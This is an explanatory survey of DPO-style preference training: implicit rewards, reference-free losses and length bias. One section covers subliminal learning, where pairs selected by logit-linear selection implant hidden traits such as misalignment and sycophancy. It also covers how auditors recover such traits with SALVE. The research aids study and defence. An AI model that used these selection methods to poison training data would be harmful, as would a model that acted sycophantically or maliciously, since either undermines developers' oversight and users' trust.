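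This result undermines the older explanation for differences in reward accuracy. But Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of generating good answers may still explain why DPO and RLHF produce different policies.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* also attributes the problem to the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities. According to the paper, training on token probabilities is inefficient when the vocabulary is large and many tokens are rare. It reports that scoring responses without the log-softmax improves the implicit reward model. This partly fits the token-level analysis, since the softmax lowered the reward of "certainly" in the example above. But removing the softmax would still have left "certainly" tied with "nope", because neither logit changed.

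### Labelling new pairs

Besides selecting training data, implicit rewards can label new responses for another round of DPO. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called DICE. The current policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses of a new pair. The policy then trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the original data, and serves as the reference model for the next round.

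Without a correction, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character, set to bring the average difference close to zero. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. From the same starting models, two more rounds on the original pairs alone lowered Zephyr's win rate to 5.0% and raised Llama's to 21.0%. The researchers found no further improvement after three rounds, and they warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

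They also compared reward models' labels with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of responses that Zephyr had written. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs, and an explicit model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%. An implicit reward may therefore do better on its own policy's output than on other text.

Tests of the resulting policies favour explicit labels. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, whose win rate after ordinary DPO was 10.1%. The win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports a higher final win rate with explicit labels (72.7%) than with implicit ones (66.8%). Replacing the explicit model's yes-or-no labels with its estimated preference probabilities raised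 the win rate to 74.3%. Self-labelling improves a policy, but a developer with the resources to train a separate preference model will probably get a better policy by using one.

### Scoring reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps show where the reasoning went wrong. Training one normally requires a label for every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids these labels by training an implicit reward only on whether the final answer is correct. The score of an unfinished solution is β times its log-ratio so far, and the score of a step is the amount by which that step changes the solution's score.

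They justify this with an identity. If r is the implicit reward of a finished solution, the score of its first t tokens is

q_t = β × log(average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model might continue).

If r is the log-ratio reward of a whole solution, exp(r/β) is the ratio π/π_ref for that solution. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations of the first t tokens gives the ratio for those tokens alone, because the policy's probabilities for all continuations add up to one. Taking the log and multiplying by β then gives the reward for the first t tokens, which always lies between the average and the maximum reward of the continuations. For example, if β = 1 and two continuations that are equally likely under the reference model have rewards 0 and 2, the reward for the first t tokens is log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43.

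The identity holds for any two language models, even badly trained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the implicit reward, but it does not guarantee that the implicit reward scores the continuations accurately.

Yuan and colleagues found that implicit process rewards selected better solutions to mathematics problems than a baseline trained on estimated step labels. Collecting those estimates took 38.8 times as much computation as training from final answers. Only the version trained with KTO became better at solving problems itself, although it was the worst at scoring solutions.

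Later work has found the scores of individual steps less reliable. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the ambiguity described earlier, that labels for whole responses do not determine the reward of each token. They still use the log-ratio, but train it at every token. At each token, they divide the log-ratio accumulated so far by the number of tokens so far, and train the result to predict whether the solution will end correctly.

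The table compares how well reward models built on Qwen3 chose among complete solutions (accuracy in percent) and located errors in ProcessBench, a set of solutions in an unfamiliar format (F1 score, where higher is better):

| Reward model | Choosing solutions, 0.6B | Locating errors, 0.6B | Locating errors, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, trained with DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Implicit, trained on final answers | 25.1 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
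| Explicit (Q-RM) | 27.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| Implicit, trained at every token | 28.1 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

The older implicit models were nearly as good as the others at choosing solutions, but with the smaller network they were much worse at locating errors. Training at every token closed this gap while still using the log-ratio, so the weakness comes largely from what the usual loss leaves undetermined. The differences were much smaller with the 8-billion-parameter network. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also describes token-level implicit rewards as noisy, and scores whole turns of a conversation instead.

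### Adding a log-ratio to another model

A log-ratio can also adjust the predictions of a model that took no part in the training. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. At each position, they compute

log-probability from a large base model + (log-probability from a small fine-tuned model − log-probability from the small base model),

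and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. This follows the formula for the optimal policy, with the large base model as the reference and the small models' log-ratio as the reward. It is an approximation, because the exact formula would rescale over whole responses and not token by token.

The paper's illustration is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

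| | Paris (correct) | Another city | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Large base model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Large base model × ratio | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The small model learned from fine-tuning to answer with a place rather than a year, but it still favours the wrong city. The large base model favours the right city over the wrong one but often gives the year. Combined, the two models answer "Paris" 76% of the time.

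The combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from using a large fine-tuned model instead of a small one, across three model families and two sets of questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The gain in helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the log-ratio transfers a way of responding better than it transfers the full benefit of large-scale fine-tuning.

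Emulated fine-tuning has to run two small models alongside the large one, but *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) needs only one. It trains a network to output a reward for every possible next token, so that the old base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward) fit a set of demonstrations. A developer can then replace the base model and keep the reward network. On tests of mathematics and instruction following, this method was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning, used less memory and generated text faster. The old and new base models must have the same vocabulary, which rules out many combinations.

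*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses the transferred score for training, with the log-ratios of weak models supervising a stronger one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) treats the log-probability difference between any two models as a relative implicit reward, even if the models are not related by fine-tuning. It found that very rare tokens distort the raw difference. A token whose probability goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log-ratio of 6.9, whereas one that goes from 40% to 80% has a log-ratio of 0.69. The paper therefore weights each log-ratio by the token's probability under a mixture of the two models, so that tokens too rare to affect the output no longer dominate the ranking.

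## Can preference pairs teach a trait that their text does not show?

A single model can supply both log-probabilities in a log-ratio if it scores a response once with a system prompt and once without. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, such as "always answer in Spanish". *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to choose training data. Its method, logit-linear selection, picks pairs from an ordinary English preference dataset, and a model trained on those pairs starts to answer in Spanish.

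The method extends earlier work on subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. Anthropic reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other this way, probably because both came from the same checkpoint. Transfer between unrelated models was weak or absent.

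### The selection score is a DPO margin

Logit-linear selection needs a preference dataset, a teacher model and a system prompt s that describes the trait. The score of a pair is

[log π(chosen|x,s) − log π(rejected|x,s)] − [log π(chosen|x) − log π(rejected|x)].

The program scores each preference pair by how much the system prompt raises the teacher's preference for the chosen response. According to Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), it then divides each score by the length of the responses, discards pairs with negative scores and keeps a top fraction of the rest. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, without the system prompt.

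Before the division by length, the score is exactly the DPO margin divided by β, with the prompted teacher as the policy and the unprompted teacher as the reference model. Regrouping the four terms shows this:

[log π(chosen|x,s) − log π(chosen|x)] − [log π(rejected|x,s) − log π(rejected|x)] = ρ_chosen − ρ_rejected.

Suppose that the two replies about the dense loaf are in the dataset, that the labeller chose the specific reply B, and that the system prompt asks for Spanish. Both replies are in English, so the prompt makes both less probable. With invented figures for the prompted model:

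| | Reply A (rejected) | Reply B (chosen) | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system prompt | −12 | −45 | −33 |
| With the system prompt | −19 | −50 | −31 |
| Log-ratio | −7 | −5 | +2 |

The pair scores +2 because the prompt lowers B's log-probability by less than it lowers A's. Without the subtraction, the pair would score −31, or +31 if the labeller had chosen A. Almost any system prompt would then give similar scores, because its effect would be small compared with that of text frequency.

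The prompted teacher's DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(β × score), where the score has not yet been divided by length. The pairs with the highest undivided scores are therefore those on which the prompted teacher has the lowest loss, even though it never trained on them. For this pair, with β = 0.1, its loss is 0.598, below the 0.693 at which every student starts. A student can lower its loss by changing in the way the system prompt would have changed it.

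### How weak correlations add up

The proposed explanation starts from a regularity in log-probabilities. Imagine a table with a row for every system prompt, a column for every combination of a user prompt and a response, and the response's log-probability in each cell. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that tables of this kind have a low approximate rank in many modern models. This means that a vector for each row and a vector for each column are enough to reconstruct the cells approximately:

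log π(y|x,s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x,y).

Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest thinking of vectors with about 10,000 numbers, which is tiny compared with the number of possible texts. The effect of a system prompt is then a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(no prompt), and the score of a pair is approximately

v · (ψ(x, chosen) − ψ(x, rejected)).

Most pairs have nothing to do with owls or Spanish, but their difference vectors still point slightly towards or away from v. In a hypothetical example, each selected pair contributes a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.05 along v and the rest in a random direction. Each vector is almost perpendicular to v, but when 10,000 of them are summed, the components along v add up to 500, while the random parts largely cancel and leave a length of about 100. The sum therefore points close to v. Real pairs also share other directions, such as helpfulness, so a student learns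 those too.

Figures from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, fit this picture. They scored four public datasets for a system prompt about loving owls:

| Dataset | Pairs scored | Share with a positive score | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 1,550,000 | 48% | 37,209 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 327,976 | 47% | 15,000 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,878 | 47% | 14,995 |
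| OpenAssistant | 32,939 | 42% | 13,978 |

Slightly fewer than half of the pairs lean towards owls. In the full datasets, pairs that lean the other way roughly balance them, but selection removes this balance.

To connect this to training, Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that fine-tuning mostly changes φ(no prompt) and leaves the vectors ψ nearly unchanged. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) states the resulting theorem informally. If the teacher is close to the student's reference model and the linear approximation holds, then any student that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs has log-ratio margins that correlate with those of the prompted reference model. The theorem guarantees only this correlation, not that the student will behave as if it had the prompt.

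The theory also suggests why preference data suits the method. Supervised fine-tuning examples tend to point towards the dataset's purpose, whereas the differences between chosen and rejected responses point in more varied directions. The Stanford slides note that it is still an open question whether low rank causes the effect.

### Traits and transfer between models

Shetty describes experiments with Tulu 2.5, a preference dataset for training helpful assistants. OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored the pairs, and the researchers kept the top tenth and removed examples directly related to the trait. They tested three kinds of trait:

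- **A favourite animal.** The training data contained no mention of the animal. The evaluation counted mentions of it in 100 answers to each of ten general questions. One answer about household budgets warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.
- **Another language.** All the training data was in English, and the evaluation counted answers in the target language.
- **An evil ruler.** The system prompt described a despot who wants to subordinate humanity, and a judge model counted misaligned answers.

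Aden-Ali and colleagues report that all three kinds of trait appeared, and that a subset selected with one model also worked on students from other model families. The theory explains this transfer by assuming that different models have similar vectors ψ. In lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) stress that the pairs contain no encrypted message. In their view, the training brings out tendencies that the student already had.

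In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) report an independent replication with a smaller teacher. They had OLMo-2-1B-Instruct select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs for sycophancy and another 25,000 for misalignment. They then trained the teacher and four unrelated models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on the selected pairs increased the targeted trait compared with both the original models and models trained on random pairs.

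### Labels from a biased judge

Logit-linear selection keeps the original labels and chooses which pairs to use. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a trait by labelling responses that a neutral model wrote. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. A second copy of the same model was the judge. It computed each continuation's log-probability with a system prompt about loving an animal, minus its log-probability with a neutral system prompt. The continuation with the largest difference became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected response. Of all the possible pairs of the five continuations, this one has the highest logit-linear score before any division by length.

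The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They then asked both to pick a favourite animal from a list of five. The table shows how far apart the two students were on a preference score based on the probabilities of the answers:

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on one response per pair | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
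| DPO | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 6.57 | 12.13 | 4.48 |
| Second round of DPO on new responses | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |

DPO transmitted the preferences for cats and lions much more strongly than supervised fine-tuning did, but hardly transmitted the preference for pandas. After DPO, the student with normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no effect. A second round strengthened the effect for supervised fine-tuning and weakened it for DPO.

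Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as a channel of one bit per pair. But the judge also chose which two of the five continuations to use, and there are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst from five, which amounts to about 4.3 bits.

The program also read the judge's log-probabilities directly, an advantage that most judge models lack. When the prompted judge had to state which of two continuations it preferred, the effect disappeared or reversed. The student with normal labels came out ahead on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. With a judge that had been fine-tuned to love the animal and also had the system prompt, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. The experiment shows that labels can carry a hidden preference, but gives little reason to think that an ordinary written judgment often does.

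### A trait that nobody selected for

A standard training pipeline could also pass on an unwanted trait by accident. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the preference data had no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the data was multi-turn conversations, and in the 11 cases where a user corrected a fact, the correction was usually justified.

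The likely source is the difference between the models that wrote the responses. In the half of the data that pairs a large Qwen model with a very small one, the large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. If one model C writes all the chosen responses and another model R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), the log-ratio of the two writers. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

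π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × (p_C(y|x)/p_R(y|x))^(1/β).

The optimum therefore favours whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. The formula covers only the prompts in the data, so the student has to generalise from them to conversations where a user objects.

To test the idea, the researchers trained 15 student models on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% with the original Qwen pair and 0.6% with the labels reversed.

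Six other objectives that contrast good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. These include SimPO and ORPO, which have no reference model. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast between the two responses seems to matter more than the reference model.

Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs to remove the signal had only a weak effect, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. Using logit-linear selection to pick the most sycophantic pairs also did little more than choosing pairs at random, although the method worked on Tulu 2.5. When the same two models write every pair, most pairs may already carry the signal, so selection would add little.

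### When the trait fails to transfer

Subliminal effects depend heavily on the details of training. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that only a few traits transfer in experiments with number sequences, and that the model, the kind of data, the optimiser and its settings affect which ones do. For example, GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

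Feng and colleagues studied how the training method affects logit-linear selection, using OLMo-2-1B-Instruct as both teacher and student. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and add a small trainable update to each weight matrix. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix. Wherever the owl trait transferred, training low-rank adapters transferred it more strongly than training all the weights. Rank had a milder effect. As it rose, transfer fell on some datasets and stayed about the same on others.

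Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 also strengthened the trait on the two datasets tested, even though a larger β keeps the student closer to its reference model. At 0.64, some or all of the gain disappeared, although reward accuracy on new pairs kept improving. At 0.02 or below, students became incoherent or barely acquired the trait. This fits poorly with the theory, since Shetty mostly reasons about the limit in which β approaches zero.

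Feng and colleagues suggest that a simple preference needs only a simple change to the model, and that restricting the update favours such changes. For each student, they chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait while keeping the text coherent. Their results therefore show how strong the effect can become, and a typical run may show a weaker one. A harmless result from one training run on a dataset does not rule out a strong effect in another.

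### Recovering the hidden prompt

Reading a dataset is not a reliable way to predict the behaviour it will cause. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), people identified the behaviour correctly 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A language model used as an auditor was right 57% of the time.

An auditor who already suspects a trait can test for it directly with the selection score. In an ordinary dataset, about half the scores should be positive, whereas a dataset made by logit-linear selection has only positive scores under the model used to select it. But the auditor would have to guess both the trait and a suitable model.

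Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that searches for the system prompt instead. Because the hidden prompt gives the teacher a low DPO loss on the selected pairs, a search for prompts with a low loss may find it or something close to it. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and works in three steps:

1. It places 256 trainable vectors where the system prompt would be and adjusts them to lower the DPO loss.
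2. It asks the model to state its system prompt, which turns the vectors into text.
3. It builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the four versions with the lowest loss after each round.

To score a recovered prompt, one language model read it and made five guesses about how training would change a model's behaviour. Another checked whether any guess matched the real trait. For almost every student model and trait, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that scored well. Scores on randomly chosen pairs were close to zero. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". Another, from the sycophancy data, included a promise to give only compliments and a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs".

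On number sequences, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also found the trait in data that had barely changed the student, which suggests that the data contained the trait but the student had not learned it. Changing how the student trained, for instance by updating only its token embeddings, then made the trait appear.

SALVE has so far been tested only on datasets that researchers built to contain a hidden effect, usually one produced by a real prompt. A single recovered prompt may capture only the strongest effect in a dataset, and parts of the prompt can be made up, as with the carbs. An auditor who does not know the hidden effect would also have to decide which of several recovered prompts to believe.

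## Can the reference model be dropped or replaced?

Some preference methods score responses using only the policy's probabilities. Others keep a reference model, but it isn't a frozen copy of the initial policy.

The main reasons for dropping the reference model are the training time and memory it takes and a mismatch between how the model is trained and how it is used. The savings in time and memory are modest. When Meng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, leaving out the reference cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO program. A developer who computes the reference log-probabilities in advance gets the same memory saving.

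A stronger argument for dropping the reference model is that DPO trains the log-ratio, while a deployed assistant samples from the policy alone. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

### SimPO, CPO and ORPO

Their alternative, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), uses that average as the score:

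SimPO loss = −log σ(β × log π(chosen)/|chosen| − β × log π(rejected)/|rejected| − γ),

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths of the responses in tokens. Dividing by length stops a long response from scoring badly just because it has more tokens. The last term, γ, is a fixed target margin, unrelated to the γ that scales the reference term in Cho's version of DPO. It raises the lead that the chosen response needs before the pair loses weight in training. Good settings were 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair's weight falls to one half when the chosen response leads by 0.5 nats per token.

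Suppose that the stock reply A about the dense loaf has 8 tokens and the specific reply B has 25. Their log-probabilities of −12 and −45 then average −1.5 and −1.8 per token, so a gap of 33 nats shrinks to 0.3. The weights at the start of training change accordingly:

| Score | Weight if the labeller chose B | Weight if the labeller chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability (β = 0.1) | 0.964 | 0.036 |
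| SimPO (β = 2, γ = 1) | 0.832 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.500 | 0.500 |

SimPO does not remove the mismatch completely. The probability of sampling a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a 25-token reply can have a higher average log-probability per token than an 8-token reply and still be far less likely.

Two other reference-free methods add a likelihood term for the chosen response. CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) compares raw log-probabilities:

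CPO loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected)) − λ log π(chosen).

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) first converts the average log-probability back into a per-token probability p, and then compares the odds, p/(1 − p):

ORPO loss = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected)).

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show in *Rainbow PO* that ORPO's comparison is close to SimPO's when the two averages are similar. ORPO has no target margin, and 1/(1 − p(rejected)) replaces β. For the bread pair with A rejected, that factor is about 1.3, so ORPO pushes the two replies apart less strongly than SimPO does.

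Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of each method and compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2. The results are length-controlled win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo. The "base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on public data, while the "instruct" models were finished chat models.

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
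| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

Only one of the three reference-free methods beat DPO, so dropping the reference does not in itself improve results. Removing length normalisation from SimPO cut its win rate on the Mistral base model from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's, while removing the target margin instead cut it to 16.8%. Raising the margin kept improving accuracy on held-out pairs, but beyond a certain point it made the model's responses worse and lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses.

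SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point, but Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. They acknowledge that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates. This happened to the base model trained with SimPO in the 2026 comparison described earlier.

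### Dropping the reference means using a uniform one

If a reference model gave every response the same probability, its two log-probabilities would cancel within each pair. A loss without a reference is therefore DPO with a uniform reference. For N possible responses, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is log N minus the policy's entropy, so the KL penalty turns into a bonus for entropy. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the loss on raw log-probabilities corresponds to maximising

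(average reward) + β × (entropy of the policy).

This is the objective that Xiao and colleagues used for preference matching, and its plain version led to unnatural text.

SimPO only partly fits this reading. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference and interprets its margin γ as the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under that reference. But a uniform distribution gives both responses the same probability, which would make γ zero. Zhao and colleagues interpret γ as the effect of an imaginary reference that always favours the chosen response by a fixed amount per token. When they added a margin to ordinary DPO, performance fell steadily as the margin grew, so a margin seems to help only when there is no real reference.

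Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derived SimPO from the entropy objective and described length normalisation and the margin as practical additions. They also tested whether this objective works online, where the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, replacing the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens.

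At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty works well, all three models over-optimised the reward regardless of the bonus size. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The smallest improved on its starting point but did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Suppose that the policy has drifted towards a 20-token string of gibberish, with a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −100 under the reference. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty reduces the string's reward by 8 points. The entropy bonus adds 0.1 points, because it depends only on the policy's probability. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts further from sensible text, which pushes the policy back, but the entropy bonus has no such effect.

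Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. Reversing the sign of the entropy bonus prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so the bonus is probably not the only cause.

They suggest that SimPO works offline because a fixed dataset limits what the policy can exploit, and because the target margin takes the place of the reference model. In a DPO run, they found that the reference's log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, much like a constant. But they plotted averages over batches, which can hide large differences between pairs. The bread pair has a gap of −33 or +33 nats, depending on which response is labeled as chosen, and two such pairs with opposite labels would average to zero.

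### Length normalisation does not correct for wording

Text frequency depends on wording as well as length, and dividing by the number of tokens corrects only for length. Suppose two responses of equal length differ by 2.58 nats per token, the gap between the most common and the rarest words in the FreqBLiMP tests. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO starts with a weight of 0.998 if the labeller chose the response with rare words and 0.015 if the labeller chose the other. DPO starts at 0.5 in both cases, because the reference model assigns the same low probability to the rare words.

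Averaging also tends to favour longer responses, as described earlier. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) confirms this on UltraFeedback with two base models. It argues that this gives models a shortcut, because a low-quality response scores lower if it stops early, whatever its content. Training cannot shorten a stored response, so a model could only use the shortcut by learning to stop too soon. To prevent this, *REFA* penalises the probability of the end-of-text token in proportion to how far a response falls short of a target length, normally the length of the longest response to the same prompt.

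### DPO's own length bias

A reference model does not prevent length bias either. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets in which the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as either kind of response, and lower values of β made them even longer.

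The implicit reward showed little or no correlation with length on the training responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. The bias therefore appears mainly outside the training data, so a developer who checks only the training pairs would miss it. Liu and colleagues found a likely mechanism in a different model, where DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-text token more than that of any other frequent token. A smaller β lowered it further.

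To counter the bias, Park and colleagues subtract α points of reward per token in the RLHF objective. The derivation of DPO then gives

−log σ(β(ρ_chosen − ρ_rejected) + α(|chosen| − |rejected|)).

With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73. Training thus relies more on pairs whose preference cannot be explained by length. Among models with similar average response lengths, those trained with the length term won up to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

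In one dialogue run, the ordinary DPO model nearly doubled its answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the length term, the win rate improved throughout two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long.

DPO does not always lengthen responses. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, the average response from Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 1,899 characters to 1,837 with DPO and to 1,825 with SimPO. This model already wrote long answers, and it had generated both responses in each training pair.

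Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

−log σ(β × ρ_chosen/|chosen| − β × ρ_rejected/|rejected|).

The subtraction removes the effect of common or rare wording. The division stops small changes from adding up over long responses, so a rise of 0.02 nats in every token's log-probability counts the same at any length. Every pair still starts with a weight of one half. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote shorter responses than ordinary DPO models at every β they tried.

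### How closely should the policy follow its reference?

Liu and colleagues measured how much DPO depends on β by training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with ranking accuracy on held-out pairs in brackets, both in percent:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 (43.5) | 8.5 (43.9) |
| 0.1 | 14.0 (49.5) | 9.4 (46.2) |
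| 0.05 | 13.3 (51.3) | 10.0 (48.3) |
| 0.02 | 16.1 (54.4) | 10.5 (53.6) |
| 0.01 | 16.3 (60.5) | 7.9 (60.5) |
| 0.005 | 12.4 (70.4) | degenerate text (68.0) |

The best values of β were well below the common setting of 0.1, but close to the point where training broke down. Ranking accuracy kept rising after the responses had gotten worse. At low β, a growing share of tokens had extreme log-ratios. A constraint on whole responses does not prevent this, because it can be met even when one token changes a lot, as long as the many others change only slightly.

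They then tested whether DPO needs the reference at all. One alternative used the policy's log-probability alone, without length normalisation. The other subtracted the log-probability that the frozen model gives the response without any prompt, which makes the score the pointwise mutual information between prompt and response. With the best β for each, Mistral 7B gave these results:

| Score | Win rate (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) | Average length |
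|---|---|---|---|
| log π(y given x) − log π_ref(y given x), as in DPO | 16.3 | 60.5 | 359 |
| log π(y given x) − log π_ref(y) | 13.6 | 60.2 | 389 |
| log π(y given x) | 12.8 | 69.7 | 745 |

The score without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but the model trained with it wrote answers twice as long and won least often. Even a baseline that ignored the prompt kept the length close to DPO's. The comparison did not include SimPO, so it shows that a reference-free loss needs some other correction, but not that such a loss must be worse than DPO.

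Careful tuning also changes the ranking of published methods. An earlier DPO model trained with β = 0.1 scored 13.4%, but DPO with β = 0.01 beat the 14.7% scored by a comparable ORPO model.

### A stronger reference model

The reference limits what DPO can achieve, because the optimal policy is a reweighted version of it. A better model might therefore make a better reference. Liu and colleagues tried two, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had win rates of 20.6% and 34.4% themselves. The table shows the best result for each combination:

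| Policy | Its own starting point as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each policy did best when the reference was a stronger model from its own family (Tülu 2 7B is a fine-tuned Llama 2). With the other reference, it did worse than under DPO with its own starting point as the reference. The researchers suggest that the policy and reference must be similar, but they have no measure of similarity that would identify a good match in advance. A shared vocabulary is apparently unnecessary, since Tülu 2 and Llama 3 split text into different tokens and DPO needs only the probability of each whole response.

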